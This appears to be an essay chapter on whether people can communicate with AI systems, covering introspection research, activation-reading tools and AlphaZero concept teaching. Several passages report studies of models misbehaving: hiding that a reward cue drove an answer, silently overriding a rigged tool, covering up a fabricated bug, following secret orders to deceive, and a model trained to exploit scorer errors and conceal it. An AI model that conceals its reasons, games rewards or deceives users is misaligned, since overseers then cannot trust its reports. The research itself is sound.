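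A model's lack of a human body and life matters more for some words than for others. When it uses "Paris", "seven" or "checkmate", both it and the person can check the result against something outside the conversation. When it writes "I'm enjoying this", it uses words learned from people who had feelings to report. It could have learned to write them whether or not it has any state they describe, so a fluent sentence isn't enough evidence that it does. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) goes further and argues, following Wittgenstein, that psychological words would make sense only for an artificial form of life that resembled human psychology.

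### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's activations might provide such evidence. Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Most of the features that researchers have named in language models stand for concepts, which are not enough to identify a proposition. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the proposition would not reveal the model's attitude to it. A model that represents the outbreak of a war might be predicting it or aiming for it.

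The American philosopher David Lewis set out the human version of this problem in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour to work from. Researchers who have a language model's weights are much closer to Lewis's starting point than to Davidson's.

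Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log", which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an estimate that moving the queen to f8 would give an 80% chance of winning, and the goal of making that move. Researchers have made a start with probes that can read simple facts from a model's activations, such as that Greg lives in Italy. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches each name to its country. This method works only for kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance, and it shows what the model represents as true but not its goals. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

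People could compare a model's thought log with what it writes, which could help show whether the model is sincere. But people have to be able to understand the log, and Chalmers accepts that some of a system's propositions may not be expressible in human language. He suggests new notation for them, though it might capture them only imperfectly. Even with a perfect log, Wittgenstein's point about the lion would still apply, because people might know every goal of a system and still not understand why anyone would have them.

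### Four conditions for two-way communication

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that any exchange with a language model is one-sided because only people decide what counts as correct, only people are accountable for what is said, and a model's output matters only if people take it up. He thinks greater capability won't change this.

He is right that nobody can hold a model to a promise as they would a colleague. But his criterion concerns a speaker's standing in a human practice, and he says no behavioural evidence could satisfy it, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that informs people from one that misleads them. A three-year-old isn't very accountable either, but one who shouts that the bath is overflowing has told the family something important.

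Conditions that a system could pass or fail in a test are more useful here. The problems that Quine, Davidson and Wittgenstein raised suggest four:

1. Shared reference. Both sides use a word for the same things, including in cases that neither has met before. The classifier that called snow "wolf" fails this condition.
2. Statements that track the speaker's real state. If the speaker's beliefs, aims or reasons were different, what it says about them would be different too. Researchers can test this by changing a model's activations and asking it what it notices. In work that Fenoglio cites, models showed some ability of this kind, but a highly unreliable one.
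3. Repair. Either side can notice a misunderstanding, ask what the other means and get an answer that helps. The test is whether the listener then does better on new examples, because a model can rephrase a sentence without making it any clearer.
4. Effects in both directions. What each side says changes what the other goes on to think or do. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it can still learn from examples and corrections within a conversation. For people, the hardest test is whether they can learn something from the model that no person knew, perhaps with new words for it.

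A system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and can meet some without the others. For example, a chess program that always beats its opponent and never explains a move affects how the opponent plays, but gives the opponent no chance to repair misunderstandings.

By talking to a system and watching what happens, people can test whether they and the system refer to the same things, whether they can repair misunderstandings, and whether each affects the other. They don't need to know how the system works to do this. Testing whether its statements about itself match its actual state is much harder this way, because training can produce a reassuring sentence whatever that state is. So people can communicate with an opaque system about rabbits, boats and chess, but they may have to understand part of how it works before they can rely on what it tells them about itself.

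## What a language model can say about its own workings

In 2025, after Claude had correctly added two numbers, researchers at Anthropic asked it how it had done so. Claude described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that traced the Dallas answer, found that the model's circuits had estimated the total and worked out its last digit in parallel, then combined the two.

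Claude learned to explain addition from texts by people, who do carry the one, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match what its own circuits do. People make similar mistakes about themselves. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the arithmetic case with choice blindness. In one experiment, people choose between two photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected, and many of them explain why they chose it. Dehaene and Naccache think that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. For example, people can explain how they worked out a tip but not how they recognised the waiter.

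Language models may have a similar boundary, with some of their workings open to report and the rest closed.

### Reasons that never reach the page

A model can also fail to mention what determined its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of code specifying a small reward for even numbers, followed by a user's request for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt alter this effect, and it doesn't seem to occur on Anthropic's public interface.

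In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculating tool for a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch, so a user would have assumed the tool had worked. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that it relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

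A model's answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning it writes out first. Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated 24 several times in its reasoning and still answered 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer during training. A reader can catch this mismatch because both numbers are on the page, but nobody could have discovered the reward's influence by reading the answer.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

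Two-way communication requires a speaker's statements to reflect its real state. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested whether language models' statements do this, using a method called concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method in detail.

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to tell him about bread, recorded its running vector just before it answered, and subtracted the average vector for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that a thought might be injected into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread pattern to the running vector at one layer while the model answered.

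A model with the pattern for "bread" in its activations may say "bread" whatever the question is, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the pattern. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. To succeed, the model must depart from its usual answer that it detects nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, and neither did the other released Claude models, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injected patterns did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement doesn't explain the result.

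In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even successful reports were only partly verified. After an injection of "constellations", the model said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment confirms that the model detected the injection and identified its topic, but the model may have invented the vividness.

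Lindsey also tested what models say about their intentions. In one case, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. Its claim therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The claim was also false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

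*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the ability to detect injected thoughts comes from the later stages of training. Before its training as an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The finished model had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to refuse things also teaches them to deny having internal states. If so, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

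### How the Jacobian lens finds reportable words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of which activations a model can report. The study draws on global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace from which all the processors can read. People can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing.

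People can put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers looked for activations in Claude with the same feature. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a very small change to the running vector for one token at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vectors for that token and later ones, and so the words the model is likely to write. The effect of such a small change is nearly proportional to its size, so a table called a Jacobian can record how much each number in a final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes.

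The table for a single text reflects both what the model is generally inclined to say and how it happens to be using a word there. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for positions t′ from t onwards

Here h(t) is the running vector for token t at the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's output vector for token t′. Each layer has its own J. In a model like Kimi K3, whose vectors have 7,168 numbers, each J would have about 51 million entries.

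To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and rescale the result. They then apply W, the weights with which the model's own final step scores each token:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the highest-scoring tokens in the middle layers included "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer.

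The lens also gives each token a direction in the space of activations. The J-space is everything a model can represent by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

### From soccer to rugby, and from spider to ant

A list of plausible words could be a by-product that the model never uses, like the rhythms in the microprocessor. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. They measured how strongly the running vector pointed along the directions for two words, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

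In one test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped it for rugby, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. In trials with fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, a swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The researchers also split the model's full pattern for a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it put the new word in the top five 59% of the time. Swapping the outside part did this only 5% of the time, and 0% of the time when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

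The J-space affects reasoning as well as reports. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such a swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it computed "8". This is evidence against a less interesting explanation, that the pattern for "spider" might have contained a little of the pattern for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

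In one swap, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text. Its report matched the edited J-space but misidentified a language the model could still read and write.

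A person could have caught that error by asking the model for another paragraph, but not by asking follow-up questions, because its answers about authors, greetings and currencies were all consistent with the mistake. Observing what a model does is a better way to check its description of itself than asking it for more description.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space at once. For each token, they set the running vector's components along the ten most active directions to zero across a range of layers. They left alone the directions for the words the model was about to write, so that the test would affect its silent reasoning more than its output.

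Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. It did about as well as before at judging whether a text was favourable, answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from almost perfect to near zero in the strongest version of the test. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

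The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think that writing lets the model keep intermediate results in the text instead of in the J-space. Written reasoning can therefore help the model reach its answer, though it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

Removing the J-space also changed how the models described experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used words for feelings and sensations. With ten directions removed in some of the middle layers, it wrote more mechanically. The same thing happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support this kind of language whoever it is about, so the result doesn't show that the model was reporting its own feelings.

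### More than nine tenths outside

The J-space, which is what the lens identifies as reportable, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Variation measures the size of a signal, not its importance, and much of what lies outside is routine processing, such as grammar, so it doesn't follow that nine tenths of the model's thoughts are secret. The lens also misses some things a model may be able to report. It works with single tokens, so the idea of a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and an idea with no short name might not appear at all.

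The boundary also depends on the question. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line in about the right place, but no line lengths appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't change where the model broke its lines. The model used the length in both cases, but the length entered the J-space only when a question required it. Asking a model about its internal state can therefore change that state.

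Something similar may explain Claude's mistaken account of addition. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These are the results of each step, but they don't show how the model computed them. In other tests, swaps of small numbers often failed. The researchers suggest that the model may handle such numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the tokens. If single additions happen outside the J-space, Claude can't access its own method and can only repeat the one in its training texts.

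The lens has other limits. It lists words without showing how they relate, the problem Chalmers raised about features. It shows little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because they contain nothing reportable or because the lens can't read them. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Swaps often fail too. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers across a range of questions, 76 of 192 attempts produced the right new answer, and 101 did when they doubled the strength of the swap. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the J-space, so a harmful habit might leave no trace in it.

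### A workspace like the brain's?

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Anthropic invited their commentary, and some of the study's experiments came from their suggestions. They are most impressed that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. This suggests to them that a shared workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to chain steps of reasoning, reuse the results and report on them.

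In one of the experiments that Dehaene and Naccache prompted, researchers gave the model a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the implied country or any other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the role of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back an automatic response.

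They also list differences. In the brain, signals circulate between regions and can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialised cells with long fibres, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. People can keep about three or four items in working memory. The lens detects around 25 active directions, but many of these overlap, and when Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its weights.

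Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of whether Claude has subjective experience to disappear as researchers explain how conscious information is processed. Many philosophers disagree, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. The evidence about reports doesn't depend on the answer, because a swap changes what the model says whether or not it feels anything. Most of this evidence comes from Claude models whose weights are secret. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced that the company had published its code, and that anyone can try the lens on models with open weights.

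### Translating activations into sentences

A list of single words can't express a thought such as "the user's first language is really Russian". In May 2026, two months before the study of the J-space, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a short passage of English.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few sentences. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close, and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The researchers measure success as

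share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that ignores the description and always gives the mean activation, and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation. That training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

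The Russian example comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote in Russian, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

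In safety tests, both the lens and these descriptions have revealed judgments that did not appear in the models' written output, for example that a scenario was staged.

### How anyone could know that a translation is true

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that it contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. A waiter told to take the bill to the honeymoon couple may find the right table even if the two are colleagues. Similarly, the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, could be rewarded for sentences that identify an activation but are wrong about what it does in the model.

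The descriptions contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer got the topic right but named a historical source that the text never mentioned. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

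Deleting a true claim from a description generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This is some evidence that the reconstructor relies on the truth, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as standard training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also add more unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbalizer against the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one. In three families of open models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false details.

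All these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading, so they can't test a claim about the model's reasoning. The best substitute is to build a model whose secret the researchers already know. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalizers made for the models as they were before this training stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, a verbalizer may recover the nearby text from an activation and guess the word from the hints, as a human reader might.

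In a harder case, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that an AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data that had caused it, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The method clearly extracts some true information, but the investigator still missed the motive in most attempts.

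Researchers can also edit a description and see how the model's output changes. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, even numbers earned a reward, according to the verbalizer's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In another test, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time.

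Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit shows the activation affects the choice. But they point out that the activation could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would work in each case. This is a fair point about the word "belief", but "because of the reward" is a good explanation of why the model gave an even number in all three cases, and the edit supports it.

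*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This test doesn't measure whether the claim describes how the model then uses the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set more practical tests, including whether the descriptions show that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. They got better results and fewer false claims by using activations from several layers and positions. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse, so a higher reconstruction score does not guarantee a more informative description.

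Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. The search for the faulty training data followed this advice. The description contained a guess that nobody had thought of, and the evidence for it came from other methods.

### Training a model in what it would say

People can also use the link between reports and reasoning to change what a model does. If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to report, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

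The researchers gave the model 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point in each and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then trained the model to give the same answers without seeing the principles. The training covered only these answers, not the work on the task.

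After the training, they tested the model without interrupting it. In the first test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had edited the code to create one. A score of 0 meant the model admitted the fabrication, and 1 meant it presented the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. In the second test, the model played a professional, such as a legal assistant, with secret orders to mislead the user. On a similar scale, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

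Training on ten thousand short essays about good conduct might make a model more honest in many ways, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the J-space was involved. After the training, though, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens while the model read the test prompts. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words of this kind, the score on the first test rose from 0.07 to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the model without this training. On the second test, removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, well below the original 0.38. The rest of that improvement must come from directions that weren't on the researchers' list, or from changes that the lens can't detect.

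## Teaching chess grandmasters ideas found in AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but nobody can ask it about its moves. Google DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it improved by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position, rates each legal move and estimates who will win. Its search program uses these ratings to try out promising continuations and picks a move.

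In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first version released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and chess players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Success would pass the hardest test of two-way communication.

Schut and colleagues picture two overlapping circles, one for human chess knowledge and one for the machine's. The overlap is large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. The rest of the machine's circle contains concepts that people don't have. A likely example comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of the second game, and players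 still discuss it.

Some evidence suggests that stronger play relies more on concepts that humans don't have. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may use machine concepts, or they may hold the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

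### Finding a concept and checking that it is new

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a problem. They assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, given by a vector v. Multiplying the activations for a position by v gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find such vectors without naming the concepts first, they used AlphaZero's search. For a given position it produces a best line of play and several worse ones. If the best line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along it:

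v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the best line, and z⁻(t) for the activations after t moves of a worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They preferred vectors with mostly zeros, so that each would contain little besides the idea. They also selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker, so the differences between them probably involved advanced ideas.

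Many of the resulting vectors were useless or stood for things players already know. To remove the useless ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to a half-trained copy of AlphaZero. At first, this student chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more this way than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set of examples could replace between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

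To remove familiar concepts, the researchers collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. A concept counted as new only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test, and 17 or 18 passed both that test and this test of novelty.

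The second filter measures whether an idea is typical of human games, but a grandmaster may know an idea well and seldom get the chance to play it. The players' reactions are therefore important evidence too. They described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

### Four world champions and 13 concepts

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title, and at least one still did. Each worked on three or four concepts over three rounds, with four puzzles per concept in each round. In the first round, they tried to solve the puzzles on their own. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

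| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last change as 6%, but the counts give 9 points.) Together, the four went from 25% correct to 47%.

One of the puzzles comes from the opening. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This gives the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn has moved one square. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count that is nine points for six, and most players would reject it. But the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's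 king, so White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

### Imitation or understanding

With four players and about a hundred answers, luck could account for much of the improvement. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. If the ten scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error seems to be a mistake, because this mixture of gains and losses gives at least 0.32 if scores can change only by whole puzzles. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a larger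 one.

The study also had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first set. The researchers divided the puzzles between the rounds at random, but with only four per round, one set could easily be harder than the other. They gave each player different concepts, which let them try more concepts but prevents comparing any two players on the same one.

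Even if the players really improved, they may not have learned the particular concepts. They might have noticed that the answer was usually a strange, quiet move, and looked for those. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, although they think world champions look for unusual moves anyway. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the student networks by training some on random positions. For a comparable test with people, researchers could show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and compare their improvement with that of players taught the concepts.

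The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. For another puzzle, one grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's queen move stops an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance. Someone who was only copying moves couldn't have explained this. But these are ordinary chess reasons for one move in one position, and neither the players nor the researchers could say exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The researchers also found connections between the discovered concept and named ones, including controlling space and recapturing pieces, which help to describe the concept but don't define it.

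A good further test would be to change the positions. Someone who understands the queen sacrifice should be able to say that it fails if Black's pawn is back on its starting square, while someone who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to make such sacrifices would probably play it anyway. Another test would be to have the grandmasters teach the idea to players who had never seen the puzzles.

### Concepts that nobody could learn

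The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn. This filter might have removed concepts that no person could grasp, but it might also have kept some, since a network might be able to learn things a person can't.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to the behaviour of intelligent neural networks. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to how such a system behaves, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle covers systems that contain implicit explanations within some class of complexity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave both that class and "most" to be defined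 in later work.

They also offer no argument that the principle is true. They formulated it because they think mechanistic interpretability depends on it, since researchers will not get far in explaining a model if most of the concepts it uses are beyond people. Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages gives the principle little support, because he allows that some things may fail to translate even when a large background is shared.

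A single alien concept would refute the strong form if the system's behaviour depended on it. Researchers could test whether a concept matters by removing it from AlphaZero and seeing whether the program played much worse. It would be far harder to show that nobody can learn the concept, because even if ten grandmasters failed after a year of lessons, an eleventh might succeed with a better teacher. Even a proven case would not refute the weak form, which is false only if people can't understand most of what matters. A mathematical proof could settle either form, but it would need the missing definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

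The principle also allows people as much time as they need, and any notes and tools that would help. So, like Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, it could be true but make little practical difference.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example because they had no words for what they had found. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines need new words. Shared terms such as "fork" and "pin" let chess players discuss a game quickly, without describing each pattern at length. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's version of an idea matches their own. If researchers call a pattern in a network "sentiment", they may forget to check how far it differs from what people mean by the word.

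One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary English can express anything a new word can. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not easily form words like "houseboat". Another objection is that models are becoming more like people as they grow, so the gap between them will close by itself. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once models know things that people don't.

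Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it its own vector. The researchers write prompts that contain the word and pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training changes only the new vector, so the model works exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

Two of their three experiments taught human ideas to Google's small model Gemma. In one, they asked for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never complied, but it often did when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length. In the other, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A new word for variety made its guesses much more diverse.

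The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma graded several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, so that the word stood for what Gemma rates as good. The model wrote a tiramisu recipe in rich, effusive language when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely not good, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. On average, it rated the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. A reader can learn a little from this about how Gemma rates answers, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone did.

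### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word for each of seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On a scale from 0% (the model's usual behaviour) to 100% (the behaviour in the training examples), the words averaged 92%, although the word for long answers reached only 36%.

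They then asked the model what the words meant. It had seen examples of each kind of answer but no definitions. It wrote that responses matching the word for wrong answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Since a model's account of itself can be false, the researchers tested the descriptions by putting them into prompts in place of the words. Descriptions that a stronger model had compiled from a questionnaire averaged 83%, nearly as much as the words themselves. Single synonyms did much worse, and the first one the model suggested averaged 25%.

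Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produces one-sentence answers. Few people would guess what "Give me a lack answer" means, but the request cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is a small but clear example of a word that models and people use differently, and the researchers found it by asking Gemma for synonyms and then testing its answer.

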